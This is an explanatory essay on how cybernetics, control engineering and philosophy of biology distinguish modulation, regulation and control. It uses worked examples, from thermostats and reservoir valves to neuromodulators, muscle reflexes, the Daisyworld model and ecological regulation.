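# Modulation, Regulation and Control: Why a Controller Needs a Reference Signal

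## Three words for acting on a system, and the feedback loop behind them

Modulation, regulation and control describe ways one thing affects how a system behaves. Engineers, biologists and philosophers all use these words, often interchangeably. They are terms in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and in control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with feedback. Some philosophers of biology distinguish the three and reserve "control" for systems that contain something representing the value a quantity should have. On that view, much of what people call control is something weaker. The distinction matters for telling which systems have goals and which only appear to.

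Three ways of heating a room show the difference between modulation, regulation and control. In the first, the room has a radiator with only a hand tap. When someone opens the tap further, more hot water flows through the radiator and the room gets warmer. If the sun then overheats the room, the tap stays where it is until someone turns it again. The tap modulates the temperature. Modulation means influencing how a system's output (here the temperature) varies by changing one of its inputs (here the heat), and it doesn't imply any correction.

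If an electric heater running at constant power replaces the radiator, the room warms up. A warmer room loses heat faster through its walls, so the temperature rises until the loss equals the gain. If a visitor opens the window for five minutes, the room cools. Once the window is closed, the cooler room loses less heat than it gains, so it warms back to its earlier temperature. This is negative feedback, a loop in which a change in a variable causes effects that oppose the change. Regulation means maintaining a dynamic equilibrium by negative feedback. The equilibrium is dynamic because heat keeps flowing in and out at equal rates. The heater's power, the insulation and the weather determine the temperature at which the room settles. Nobody chose that temperature, and no part of the room represents it.

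Finally, a thermostat set to 20 °C lets the heater control the room's temperature. The position of the dial is a reference signal, a physical state in the device that stands for the temperature the room should have. The thermostat measures the actual temperature and runs the heater according to the difference between the two. Control means acting in response to a variable's departure from a reference signal that the controller can access. Turning the dial to 18 °C makes the same device hold the room at that temperature, with no change to the walls, heater or weather.

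Engineers use the term "set point" for the value at which a system holds a variable. Loosely speaking, the room with the constant heater also has a set point, but only the thermostat has a part that specifies its set point.

### The loop and its law

Engineers draw the thermostat's loop as boxes joined by arrows. The plant is whatever the loop acts on, in this case the room, and a sensor measures the variable of interest. Powers (1989), in *Living Control Systems*, describes the comparator as the part that computes the difference between the reference signal and the sensor's signal. This difference, called the error signal, drives the actuator, the part that does the physical work, such as a heating element. The actuator changes the plant and the sensor measures the change, which closes the loop. Disturbances, such as a cold night or an open window, come from outside the loop and push the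 variable away from its held value. *Structures of Autonomous Perceptual Control Systems* points out that the control unit receives no separate signal for the disturbances. They reach it only through their effect on its inputs, mixed with the effect of its own output.

The simplest law for such a loop is

u = K(r − y)

Here y is the measured value, r is the reference signal, and r − y is the error. The gain, K, is a fixed number that sets how much action the controller produces per unit of error. The action, u, is the heater's power in watts. With the dial at 20 °C, the room at 17 °C and a gain of 400 watts per degree, the error is 3 degrees and the heater delivers 1,200 watts. A wall thermostat that only switches the heater on and off is cruder. The feedback is negative because y is subtracted, so heating falls as the temperature rises. If r and y were swapped, a room that was already too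 warm would get more heat, and with enough gain it would keep getting hotter until the heater reached its limit.

To see what the law does to a room takes a little more notation. Suppose the room loses k watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the outside air, whose temperature is w, and suppose it takes C joules to warm the room by one degree. Then

C dy/dt = u − k(y − w)

In words, the room warms whenever more heat comes in than goes out. Equilibrium is the temperature at which the right-hand side is zero.

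Let k be 100 watts per degree and the outside air 5 °C. A heater stuck at 1,200 watts balances the loss when the room is 12 degrees warmer than outdoors, so the room settles at 17 °C. The controlled room settles at

y = (Kr + kw) / (K + k)

which, with r at 20 °C and K at 400, also comes to 17 °C. So far there is nothing to choose between them. Then a cold front takes the outside air down to 0 °C. The room with the stuck heater loses the full five degrees and ends at 12 °C. The controlled room loses one degree and ends at 16 °C, because the larger error calls up another 400 watts. It also recovers faster from a passing chill. If C is 360,000 joules per degree, the chill from an opened window takes an hour to shrink to about 37 per cent of its size in the room with the stuck heater, and twelve minutes in the controlled one.

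In cold weather, though, the controller never gets the room to its 20 °C reference, because it produces heat only when there is an error. A higher gain narrows the gap, and at K = 1,900 the room reaches 19.25 °C when it is 5 °C outside. But engineers cannot keep raising the gain, because with any delay in the sensor or the heater the temperature starts to swing. They often add a term that accumulates the error over time, which removes the remaining gap.

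A system can obey the controller's equation, u = K(r − y), and still only regulate. Suppose the same room had no heater but shared a thin wall with a huge tank of water at 20 °C, and the wall passed 400 watts for each degree of difference. The heat entering the room would be 400 × (20 − y), which is exactly the controller's equation. The room would settle at 17 °C and drop to 16 °C when the cold front arrived, just as the controlled room did. Yet it would have no sensor or comparator, and the tank would only supply heat; its temperature would not represent anything. A thermostat, by contrast, compares its dial setting with a measurement and draws heat from a separate source. This difference in mechanism does not appear in the temperature record.

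The hand tap has no loop of this kind. Engineers call it open-loop because its output has no path back to its input, as it would in a closed loop. A heater on a timer is also open-loop. Winning (2019), in *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, gives the example of a light switch, which sets the light but isn't affected by it unless someone adds a light sensor, as with street lamps. He counts the plain switch as open-loop control, but by the definition above it only modulates, because nothing compares the light with how bright it should be.

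### Wiener and Ashby

In *Cybernetics*, subtitled "control and communication in the animal and the machine", Wiener (1948) named the idea that one feedback loop describes both machines and animals. In the preface to the second edition, he recalled that control theory had been novel and perhaps shocking when the book came out. By 1961, feedback was so well established in engineering and biology that he worried the book might seem trite.

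The vocabulary was loose from the start. In his review of *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine*, the mathematician von Neumann (1949) wrote that the book dealt with "regulatory mechanisms", though its title uses the word "control". He traced "cybernetics" to the Greek word for governor, and took the governor to be the one on a steam engine.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave regulation a theory of its own. *The ECCO System* quotes the passage in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) where Ashby names his themes as "co-ordination, regulation, and control." He started from essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits if an organism is to survive, such as its blood volume. Disturbances threaten to push these variables out of bounds, and a regulator is whatever blocks the disturbances from reaching them. Ashby's test for a good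 regulator compares the temperature records of two thermostatic water baths after a day of similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose record shows no sign of what disturbed it.

Regulation in this sense does not need feedback. Ashby counted both the tortoise's shell, which blocks blows, and the skill of a fencer who watches an opponent and parries. Both keep the essential variables where they were. He also argued that a regulator working from error can never be perfect. The water bath's thermostat cannot respond to a cold flask until the water has begun to cool, and by then some of the disturbance has already got through. The heated room stays three degrees too cold for a similar reason, because the heater produces heat only when there is an error.

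Ashby pictured control differently, as a game. One player, acting as the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, acting as the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet is the outcome. If the table lets the second player force any outcome, that player has complete control. Regulation is then roughly holding one value against all disturbances, and control is the power to choose that value. In the heated room, the person at the dial has that power. Ashby deliberately left out where the target comes from. He assumed throughout that outside considerations had already settled it, as when cats must keep dry and fish must keep wet. We can therefore use his theory to measure how well a regulator performs without knowing whether anything inside it represents the target.

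### How others use the words

In engineering courses, regulation is a kind of control. Zywno, in *Introduction to Control Systems*, lists tracking, in which the output should follow a desired reference signal, among the objectives of a control system, and treats regulation as the special case in which the reference is constant. A thermostat left at 20 °C regulates, whereas an oven that follows a programme of rising temperatures tracks a changing reference. In this usage every regulator has a reference, so the room with the constant heater does not regulate its temperature, even if that temperature is steady.

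In electronics, "regulation" can also mean a degree of steadiness, which is close to what Ashby's water-bath test identifies. The engineers' association IEEE describes regulated power supplies as using closed-loop feedback to control voltage tightly, but "load regulation" is the amount the output voltage changes as the load current goes from its minimum to its maximum. A well-regulated supply holds this change to a few millivolts.

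Some cyberneticians use "regulation" and "control" almost interchangeably. Principia Cybernetica Web's glossary entry *Regulation* collects several definitions. Iberall's covers static regulation, such as a chemical buffer that holds the acidity of a solution; dynamic regulation, in which a system switches on and off at set limits; and feedback regulation, in which an error signal drives the correction. Iberall adds that the technical name for feedback regulation is control. Oddly, this classification puts the on–off thermostat, the standard example of a controller, under dynamic regulation. Krippendorff's definition of regulation, in the same entry, is nearly the definition of control given above. The regulator detects discrepancies from some expectation and computes the action that keeps another part within limits, while the regulated part has no information about the expectation.

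Principia Cybernetica Web's *Control* (1996) instead defines control more broadly. Its controller holds a representation of the controlled system and compares it with a goal. The goal is typically an identifiable part of the system, but Turchin, Heylighen, Joslyn and Bollen, who wrote the entry, also allow a goal that is "dissolved" in the system, with no separate existence. They allow other parts of the loop to be absent in limiting cases too, and concede that most authors would probably not call some of the results control. They wanted a building block as universal as possible, but their definition makes it hard to exclude the room with the constant heater, and most of the contrast between control and regulation is lost.

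The confusion between regulation and control carries over into biology. Arias and Fernández-Arias, writing on homeostasis (the steadiness of an organism's internal conditions), describe a variable as regulated by sensors, controllers and actuators, with a set point for comparison. An engineer's control loop has the same parts. Bich and Bechtel (2022), in *Organization needs organization*, group the two terms together in the phrase "regulatory or control processes". In their account, a control mechanism measures some condition and, depending on the result, changes how another mechanism works. The account does not require a separate reference signal.

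Others rank regulation and control, but in opposite orders. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) put regulation above control, as second-order control over the processes that produce and maintain an organism. Winning puts regulation below control and reserves "regulator" for devices that count as controllers only because an agent uses or interprets them that way.

Much of this is only a difference in labels. Calling a thermostat a regulator does little harm, because the engineer who built in its reference signal knows where to find it. But nobody built one into a cell or an ecosystem. On the strict definition, saying that such a system "controls" something, rather than "regulates" it, means that it contains a reference signal, which may be false.

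### Where the three-way division comes from

The strict definition comes from work by the philosopher of science Cliff Hooker. Winning notes that a footnote in John Collier and Hooker's "Complexly organised dynamical systems" (1999) distinguishes control from regulation "in a roughly similar way" to his own. Hooker's later work on order in living and thinking systems defines all three terms. Modulation is influence on the variation of an output through variation of some input. Regulation produces a dynamic equilibrium by responding to variation in the output, typically through negative feedback. Control also requires a reference signal, accessible to the controller, that specifies the equilibrium normatively (as how things should be), and a response that depends on the departure from that reference.

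The condition of access excludes many possible reference signals. A visiting engineer may think 17 °C is exactly right for the room with the constant heater, but that value exists only in the engineer's mind, and no process in the room responds when the temperature differs from it.

Hooker made these distinctions so that influencing evolution would not be confused with steering it. Many things influence which variants arise and which survive, from the workings of the cell to the habits of a social group, but Hooker thinks they are unlikely to control evolution, either individually or together. Some probably regulate it in part, and many more only modulate it. Selection is a filter, which lets some variants through and stops others, and being a filter is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a regulator. A living system typically modulates itself in some respects and regulates itself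 in others, and Hooker allows that it may also control itself where it has norm signals, such as hunger, that indicate how far some condition is from what it needs.

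## A valve on a pipe: influence without correction

A reservoir drains through a pipe at its foot, and a hand valve on the pipe sets how fast. Deeper water presses harder, so the flow also depends on the depth. To a good approximation

q = u√h

where q is the flow in litres per second, h is the depth in metres, and u is a number that grows as the valve opens. With u at 5 and the water 4 metres deep, 10 litres leave every second. Opening the valve to u = 6 raises the flow to 12 litres, and closing it to u = 4 lowers it to 8.

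Modulation requires nothing more than this dependence. In general terms, an output y depends on an input u and on other conditions w, so that

y = f(u, w)

and changing u changes y when w stays the same. The definition leaves open what sets u. A thermostat modulates the temperature of a room, because it varies the heat, but there the heat depends in turn on the temperature. The hand valve only modulates, because nothing in it makes u depend on q.

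Suppose the reservoir has vertical sides and a surface of 36 square metres, no water comes in, and nobody adjusts the valve after it is set to 5.

| Hours | Depth (m) | Flow (litres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The flow drifts down by 1.25 litres per second every hour. At the fourth hour, someone could restore the original 10 litres per second by turning the valve to u = 10, but the valve does not adjust automatically.

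A timer could turn the valve. At a steady 10 litres per second, this reservoir drops by exactly one metre an hour, so a timer can keep the flow constant by gradually opening the valve from 5 to 5.8 after one hour, 7.1 after two and 10 after three. For those three hours, its flow record would match a perfect controller's. If a storm then raises the water level by half a metre, the flow jumps to 12.2 litres per second, but the timer continues its schedule unchanged.

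The reservoir can regulate the flow, even though the valve cannot. Suppose a stream brings in a steady 8 litres per second. With the valve at 5, the water settles at a depth of 2.56 metres, where outflow equals inflow. If someone then closes the valve to 4, the flow drops to 6.4 litres per second, but the water rises until it is 4 metres deep and the flow is back at 8. In the long run, the valve therefore modulates the depth rather than the flow. Whether a part modulates a variable depends on which variable is considered and over how long.

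Waterworks engineers use the words differently. The American military engineering manual *TM 5-813-9* says that almost any valve can control flow to some degree, but it uses "control valve" only for a powered valve that modulates the flow to give a desired pressure or flow rate. In the terms used here, such a valve modulates the flow as the last step in a loop that controls it, whereas the hand valve on the reservoir is not part of such a loop.

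### Rescher's two valves

Many people would still say that whoever stands at the valve controls the flow, and the philosopher Rescher's (1969) analysis in *Essays in philosophical analysis* supports them. His example, which Winning reproduces, has two shut-off valves one after the other on a reservoir's outlet pipe, with a person at each. Either person alone can stop the water, so each has what Rescher calls full negative control, the power to prevent an undesired result. Neither can make the water flow alone, because the other valve may be shut, so each has only partial positive control. Positive control is the power to assure a desired result, and the two people together have it in full.

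Rescher separates control from influence, which only makes a result more or less likely. Taking vitamin pills may lower the chance of catching a cold, but it doesn't determine whether one catches it. In his other example, a gambling house controls a crooked roulette wheel if it can select the number that comes up, and only influences the wheel if it can do no more than shift the odds. On a wheel with 37 pockets, a tilt that raised the chance of a 17 from 2.7 to 5.4 per cent would be influence, and a magnet that pulled the ball into the 17 every time would be control.

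Both the tilt and the magnet are modulation in Hooker's sense. Rescher sorts cases by how firmly the input fixes the result, while Hooker sorts them by whether anything corrects the result. A case can meet either criterion without meeting the other. The magnet fixes the number without sensing anything, while a thermostat with too small a heater responds to every departure from 20 °C but still cannot maintain 20 °C on the coldest night.

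### Where the desired result is

Rescher's definition of positive control mentions a desired result, so something must desire it. In the reservoir example, that is the person. No part of the valve or pipe represents 10 litres per second, so someone who took them apart could not find out what flow the person wanted.

The person's wish works as a reference signal only if they keep comparing the flow with it after setting the valve. Someone who sets the valve for 10 litres and goes home uses the wish once, to choose u. An hour later the flow is down to 8.75 litres, and the wish has no effect on it. If the person instead stays, reads a flow meter and opens the valve further whenever the flow drops below 10 litres, then the person, the meter and the valve make up a controller whose reference signal is the wish in the person's head.

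If the goal is only for some water to flow, both people succeed for hours, and Rescher has no reason to treat them differently. If the goal is exactly 10 litres per second, the person who went home cannot assure it, and the timer could do so only until the storm. Rescher's condition therefore does not require feedback, but it becomes hard to meet without feedback once the desired result is precise and the disturbances are unpredictable. To that extent, the two definitions disagree less than they seem to.

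Another of Rescher's cases shows the role of purpose. The navigator of a wartime aircraft, its only survivor, frantically works the controls to find out what they do. Rescher says that the navigator "is in control of" the aircraft, because it responds to his settings, but does not yet "have control over" it, because he cannot fit the settings to his purposes. The first phrase nearly describes modulation. The second adds a purpose and the skill to achieve it. It does not explicitly add a comparison, although it is hard to see how the navigator could keep the aircraft level without checking whether it was level. Winning thinks that Rescher's appeal to desire is too anthropomorphic for control inside cells and tries to do without it.

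### Shape without energy

The valve does differ from a lever or a gear train in where its output energy comes from, and people have often mistaken this difference for the defining feature of control. With a lever, the work that comes out at one end was put in at the other. Turning the valve takes a few joules of work, once, but the water then leaves the reservoir at 10 litres a second from a depth of 4 metres and delivers about 390 joules every second, all from its own weight.

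In 1964 Donald MacKay, a British physicist who wrote on information and the brain, distinguished devices like valves from devices like levers. In a passage that Winning quotes, he lists watercocks, steam valves, transistors and rudders as devices in which the input determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. Some of the input's energy goes into altering the structure through which the output's energy flows. MacKay says a cybernetician would call this "active control", but for levers, springs and gear trains he preferred to speak simply of action and reaction.

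An amplifier easily meets his condition. Suppose a music player feeds 1 volt to an amplifier that multiplies voltage by 20. With an input resistance of 10,000 ohms, the amplifier draws a ten-thousandth of a watt from the player. Its output, 20 volts across an 8-ohm loudspeaker, is 50 watts, half a million times as much. The input shapes the sound, but the mains supplies almost all the power. If the transistors warm up and the amplification falls from 20 to 18, the loudspeaker gets 18 volts, and nothing in this simple circuit responds to the loss. The amplifier therefore modulates the loudspeaker's voltage without regulating or controlling it.

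Principia Cybernetica Web calls K, the gain in the controller's law, the "factor of amplification". The simple amplifier has a K but no reference. Most real audio amplifiers also feed a fraction of the output back and subtract it from the input, so that a fall in the output increases the difference that the circuit amplifies. If an inner stage multiplies by 10,000 and a twentieth of the output is fed back, the overall amplification is 19.96. If the inner stage's amplification then falls by a tenth, the overall amplification changes by only about 0.02 per cent. Such a circuit is arguably a controller with the music signal as its reference, because the signal represents what the output should be at each moment and the circuit acts on the difference.

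So MacKay's energy condition counts too many things as controllers, and Winning argues that it also excludes some real ones. On a bicycle with click-stop gears, the rider's hand supplies all the energy that moves the chain from one gear to the next, yet Winning counts the shifter as a controller. Winning's later paper, *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control*, keeps a version of the energy condition as one way to tell control from other operations in a mechanism, and adds that the condition detected at the start must be systematically related to the effect at the end. This requirement helps to exclude accidents, such as a spark that sets off an explosion, but it doesn't exclude the simple amplifier, whose output is very systematically related to its input.

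MacKay had set a more demanding test in 1952. He wrote that control implies a corrective reaction, and that it must also be conceivable for the reaction to fail for lack of information. The information therefore needs a separate path that could be interrupted. This is much closer to the strict definition. Cutting the wire from a thermostat's sensor stops the corrections but leaves the heater and its fuel intact. The room that shares a thin wall with a tank of warm water has no such wire, so the only way to stop the corrections is to stop the heat. The watercock passes MacKay's 1964 test but fails the 1952 one because it corrects nothing.

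### A peptide that speeds up a rhythm

Nervous systems contain many inputs that work like the valve. Neuromodulators, for example, are substances that neurons release and that change how other neurons behave, such as how strongly they respond or how fast they fire in bursts. Much of what biologists know about them comes from the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about thirty neurons that moves the muscles of the stomach. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which a pacemaker group fires a burst and silences the others, the others recover and fire in turn, and the cycle repeats about once a second. The rhythm can continue after researchers move the ganglion and its nerves from the animal to a dish.

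Nusbaum and Marder (1989), in *A modulatory proctolin-containing neuron (MPN)*, worked with such preparations from crabs. The neuron in their title lies outside the ganglion and releases proctolin, a short peptide, into it. Stimulating this neuron sped up the pyloric rhythm when it was slower than about one cycle per second, but had little effect on its speed when it was already faster. Proctolin lets more positive charge flow into some of the neurons at voltages near those where they start to fire, so they reach their next burst sooner. The current is driven by differences in ion concentration that the neurons themselves maintain, so the peptide meets MacKay's energy condition, as the watercock does.

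Proctolin speeds up slow rhythms and hardly changes fast ones, which a ceiling on its effect can explain just as well as a set point near one cycle per second. A system that held the rhythm at that speed would also have to slow it down when it ran fast, and proctolin does not do that. The release of proctolin also did not depend on the rhythm's speed, since the experimenters decided when to stimulate. In a living crab, however, the pacemaker sends signals back to the ganglia where many modulatory neurons lie and inhibits some of those neurons, so a neuromodulator that only modulates in the dish may be part of a feedback loop in the animal.

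### Modulation as a kind of cause

Some philosophers want modulation to explain much more than the speed of a rhythm. Flament Fultot, in *Growing minds from a different seed*, thinks the nervous system modulates patterns that already sustain themselves, without sending command signals or representing the result. He rejects the picture of the nervous system as a computer that plans movements and commands passive muscles. His main evidence is the problem of redundancy. Countless combinations of muscle activity can produce the same movement, and a planner would have to choose among them every time.

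Flament Fultot has since compared modulation with two more familiar kinds of cause. A push or pull forces its effect. An instruction represents what is to happen, and something must read it and comply. Modulation sets the constraints under which the parts of a system interact freely, and the system then follows a particular course that nobody specified in advance. The pyloric rhythm fits this account well, because the neurons generate it among themselves and proctolin contains no description of it. The hand valve fits less well, because still water in a reservoir has no pattern of its own to sustain, so Flament Fultot's notion of modulation is richer than Hooker's.

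His central example is the equilibrium-point hypothesis about muscles. On this hypothesis a muscle has a threshold length, λ. When something stretches the muscle beyond λ, a reflex makes it pull with a force that grows with the excess. In a simplified form,

F = k(x − λ)

where x is the muscle's length and k its stiffness. Let λ be 20 centimetres and k be 10 newtons per centimetre. A muscle that holds up a weight of 30 newtons comes to rest at 23 centimetres, where its pull balances the weight. If the nervous system lowers λ to 18 centimetres, the muscle shortens to 21 and lifts the weight by two centimetres. No signal has specified the force, the path or the final length.

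λ could be a reference signal even though the muscle never rests at λ, because the room with the thermostat also settled short of its reference. The muscle's equation has the same form as the controller's, with the sign reversed because a muscle pulls harder as it gets longer. Flament Fultot has a better argument against calling λ a reference signal. He takes from the psychologist Michael Turvey the point that the nervous system does not fully specify λ, which emerges from other factors at a lower level. If so, there may be no single physical state that stands for the length a muscle should have. Whether such a state exists depends on the anatomy of the reflex and cannot be determined from the equation.

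## Daisyworld: a stable temperature that nothing aims at

*Biological homeostasis of the global environment* (Watson and Lovelock, 1983) describes Daisyworld, a model planet that consists of a few equations. Its temperature stays nearly level while its sun grows much brighter, although it has no thermostat. Searching Daisyworld for a reference signal is easier than searching the anatomy of a muscle reflex, because the equations describe all of its parts.

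In the 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things help to keep the Earth fit for life. Critics such as the biologist Richard Dawkins objected that this would take foresight or planning. Wood, Ackland and colleagues recount in *Daisyworld* (2008) that Lovelock invented the Daisyworld model to show that neither was needed.

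### The daisies and their sun

Daisyworld is a grey, cloudless planet with almost no greenhouse effect, where only black daisies and white daisies grow. Albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, is 0.25 for the black daisies, 0.75 for the white ones and 0.5 for bare ground, so black daisies warm the planet and white ones cool it.

Each kind of daisy spreads or shrinks according to

da/dt = a(xβ − γ)

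where a is the share of the planet that it covers, x is the share that is still bare, β is its growth rate and γ is the death rate, which is 0.3 for both kinds. The growth rate depends on the temperature T of the patch where the daisies stand:

β = 1 − 0.003265(22.5 − T)²

Growth is fastest at 22.5 °C and stops at 5 °C and 40 °C. The planet's own temperature, Tₑ, follows from the balance between the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates:

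σ(Tₑ + 273)⁴ = SL(1 − A)

Here A is the average albedo of the whole surface, σ is a physical constant, S is 917 watts per square metre and L is the brightness of the sun, with 1 as the standard. Finally, dark patches are warmer than pale ones. If Aₚ is the albedo of a patch, its temperature is approximately

T = Tₑ + 20(A − Aₚ)

Suppose both kinds of daisy are alive and the area each covers is constant. Then xβ equals 0.3 for both, so both grow at the same rate. Since the growth curve is symmetrical, the black daisies must be as far above 22.5 °C as the white ones are below it. By the last equation, their temperatures differ by 20 × 0.5, or 10 degrees. The black daisies are therefore at 27.5 °C and the white ones at 17.5 °C, however bright the sun is, and together they cover 67 per cent of the ground.

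If the sun brightens enough to warm every patch by one degree, the white daisies warm to 18.5 °C, which is closer to their best temperature, and grow faster. The black daisies warm to 28.5 °C, which is further from theirs, and grow more slowly. White cover starts to expand by about 1 per cent per unit of time, and black cover starts to shrink by about 1.2 per cent. The planet therefore reflects more light and cools, and the shift continues until the white patches are back at 17.5 °C and the black patches at 27.5 °C. This is negative feedback. The equations give the following steady states.

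| Sun's brightness (L) | Without daisies (°C) | With daisies (°C) | Black cover | White cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 | 24.6 | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 | 21.8 | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 | 20.1 | 10% | 58% |

The planet gets cooler as its sun gets brighter. Each patch keeps its temperature, but more of the patches are white, and these are cooler, so the average falls. According to Wood and colleagues, both kinds of daisy survive from L = 0.75 to 1.38. Over that range, a lifeless planet would warm by about 46 degrees, while Daisyworld cools by six or seven.

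Beyond that range the regulation weakens and then fails. In *Daisyworld revisited*, Lenton and Lovelock (2001) simulated a sun that slowly brightened and then dimmed. Black daisies began to spread at about L = 0.68. Above the range where both kinds could live, only white daisies were left, and the temperature rose with L until, at about L = 1.5, they all died and the planet jumped to around 60 °C. As the sun dimmed, white daisies could not return until L had fallen to about 1.16. A planet covered in white daisies stays cool enough for them to survive, but a lone white seedling on bare ground is only about 5 degrees cooler than its surroundings, and above roughly 37 °C it dies faster than it grows.

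While daisies lived, the planet stayed within an 11-degree range, although the same change in the sun would have warmed a lifeless planet by 60 degrees. For comparison, Lenton and Lovelock ran the model with grey daisies that had the same albedo as the ground, so they had no effect on the temperature. These daisies survived only between L = 0.74 and 1.11.

### Is the growth optimum a hidden reference?

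Nothing on Daisyworld measures the planet's temperature or stores a desired value for it. A daisy's growth depends on the temperature of its own patch, and the planet's average temperature affects growth only by changing the temperature of the patches. Watson and Lovelock noted that the daisies restore their local temperatures although "no physically real reference temperature exists within the system."

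Daisyworld also fails MacKay's 1952 test. No separate path carries information about the temperature, so someone could stop the corrections only by changing the daisies themselves, for example by making them all grey.

The obvious candidate for a reference, though, is the optimum temperature of 22.5 °C in the growth equation. Weber and Robinson (2004), in *Daisyworld homeostasis and the earth system*, call this optimum a "fixed set point". It behaves somewhat like a thermostat's dial, since if it were 25 °C, both kinds of daisy would settle 2.5 degrees warmer.

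The growth equation contains the difference 22.5 − T, which looks like an error signal, but it squares that difference, so a daisy 5 degrees too cold grows exactly as fast as one 5 degrees too hot. The squared value alone could not determine whether a heater should switch on or off.

A defender of the hidden reference can do better by taking the two kinds of daisy together. Let m be the temperature halfway between the white patches and the black ones. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives

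β(white) − β(black) = 0.0653(m − 22.5)

This difference does have a sign. When m is above 22.5 °C, white daisies increase relative to black ones until m returns to exactly 22.5 °C. In engineering terms, the balance between white and black daisies accumulates the error over time, so no error remains.

Still, almost any stable equilibrium can be rewritten as error correction, so the form of the equation can't show whether Daisyworld has a reference. What the physical parts do matters more. If competition for bare ground compares anything, it compares the growth of white daisies with the growth of black ones, and neither represents a temperature the planet should have. The 22.5 summarises how daisies respond to heat. It is not a separate state that something else reads, as the position of a dial is. Other parameters also shift the held temperatures. If heat flowed more freely between patches,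 reducing the 20 in the last equation to 10, the daisies would settle at 25 and 20 °C, but nobody would call the flow of heat a reference.

The planet does not settle at the optimum of 22.5 °C either. While both kinds of daisy are alive, its average temperature equals that value at only one brightness, about L = 0.94. With these albedos, only the bare ground, where nothing grows, stays at 22.5 °C.

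With black daisies alone, the mismatch is much larger. They heat the planet past their optimum until the heat limits their growth (Arthur 2026, *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*). At L = 1, the equations give a temperature of 36.6 °C for the daisies, 14 degrees above their optimum, and about 32 °C for the planet, which is warmer than it would be without them. Watson and Lovelock also tried a version in which white clouds form above the black daisies, so that both kinds cool the planet. The white daisies died out, and the black ones held the temperature below the optimum.

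The stability comes from the peak in the growth curve. Whether life warms or cools the planet, the temperature eventually reaches a range where more daisies mean slower growth. In *Homeostasis and rein control*, Harvey (2004) built a much simpler version that combines any peaked curve with feedback of either sign.

As with the muscle, a missed target does not by itself rule out a reference. Some versions of Daisyworld do hit the optimum. In one that Wood and colleagues describe, the daisies' albedo can mutate, and the planet stays very close to the best growth temperature over a wide range of solar brightness. This version adds nothing that measures or compares temperatures, so hitting the optimum does not show that there is a reference either.

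The results are also ambiguous when the optimum can evolve. In Robertson and Robinson's 1998 model, each kind of daisy slowly shifts its optimum towards the temperature it experiences. Black daisies in a warming world then adapt to the heat instead of giving way to white ones, and the regulation breaks down. This fits the idea that the optimum was acting as a reference, because a thermostat whose dial drifted towards the room's temperature would stop working too. But it also fits the simpler view that the feedback needs a fixed growth peak. Lenton and Lovelock objected that daisies in that model could flourish near absolute zero. When they limited how far the daisies could adapt, some regulation returned, and the range of brightness over which life survived more than doubled, from 0.82 to 1.81.

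People who work on the model often call this control anyway. *The Daisyworld Control System* (Dyke, 2009) classes Daisyworld as rein control, a term from physiology for opposing influences that can each pull but not push, like a horse's reins. White daisies pull the temperature down and black ones pull it up. The description fits, but in the terms used here Daisyworld regulates its temperature and does not control it.

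### A flame and a buffer

A candle flame keeps itself going in a simpler way. It melts and vaporises the wax it burns, and the hot air rising from it draws in fresh oxygen. Hooker says in *Interaction and Bio-Cognitive Order* that the flame partly maintains itself in these respects. But if it dies down, it does nothing to bring in more wax or air, whereas a hungry animal goes looking for food.

The flame's own loops make a decline worse, because a smaller flame melts less wax and draws in less air. Hooker's denial that the flame regulates itself at all may be slightly too strong, since a flame shrunk by a draught often grows back once the air is still, but this recovery depends on the wick and wax still being there. On Daisyworld, a loss of black daisies cools the planet, which favours the black daisies that remain. The white daisies behave like the failing flame only near the upper edge,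 where losing some of them warms the planet and so reduces their number further.

A chemical buffer is a solution that resists changes in acidity. One example is a litre of water containing 0.1 moles of acetic acid and 0.1 moles of acetate, the ion left when acetic acid loses a hydrogen ion. Its pH, the usual measure of acidity, is 4.76. Adding 0.01 moles of hydrochloric acid lowers the pH only to 4.67, because acetate takes up nearly all the added hydrogen ions. The same amount would lower the pH of a litre of pure water from 7 to 2.

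The buffer opposes the change, and its reactions constantly run in both directions, so it counts as regulation under a broad definition. Bich and colleagues would class it as dynamic stability, since the reacting substances themselves absorb the disturbance. Unlike the daisies, which grow back, the buffer gets used up. Once the added acid has consumed the 0.1 moles of acetate, more acid lowers the pH almost as much as it would in plain water.

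Seawater contains a natural buffer. *A whole-planet model of the Earth without life for terrestrial exoplanet studies* (Gilbert-Janizek, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes how dissolved carbon dioxide, bicarbonate and carbonate together set the ocean's pH, which was about 8.2 before industrialization. Nobody chose these ingredients to reach that pH, as a chemist would when mixing a laboratory buffer, and none of them represents the value 8.2.

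### What ecologists call regulation

Ecologists use "regulation" for all of this and more. Leite, de Carvalho and colleagues (2025) examined 14 review articles and two textbooks in *Regulation in ecological systems*. Most cases were of two kinds. In the first, regulation happens inside single organisms and affects their surroundings. Salmon, for example, take up salts in fresh water and get rid of them in the sea. In the second, stability arises from feedback across a whole population or ecosystem. When a mammal population grows, for example, food runs short and predators or disease kill more animals, so growth slows.

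One of their examples does not even need feedback. Poplars and their relatives produce tannins that slow the decay of fallen leaves and so reduce the nutrients in the soil. As described, this is only modulation, because nothing in the account brings the nutrients back to any particular level. The literature nevertheless calls it nutrient regulation.

Leite and colleagues looked for something stricter, a specialised subsystem that acts on the rest of an ecosystem when conditions change. They found no study that proposed one. They suspect that ecosystems cannot spare resources for emergencies as a cell can, and there is no widely accepted account of how natural selection could favour an ecosystem that set them aside. They do suggest one candidate: some plants, when insects eat them, release chemicals that attract the insects' predators. This arrangement has a detector, a signal and a response,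 spread over several species, but it isn't clear that anything in it represents how many insects there should be.

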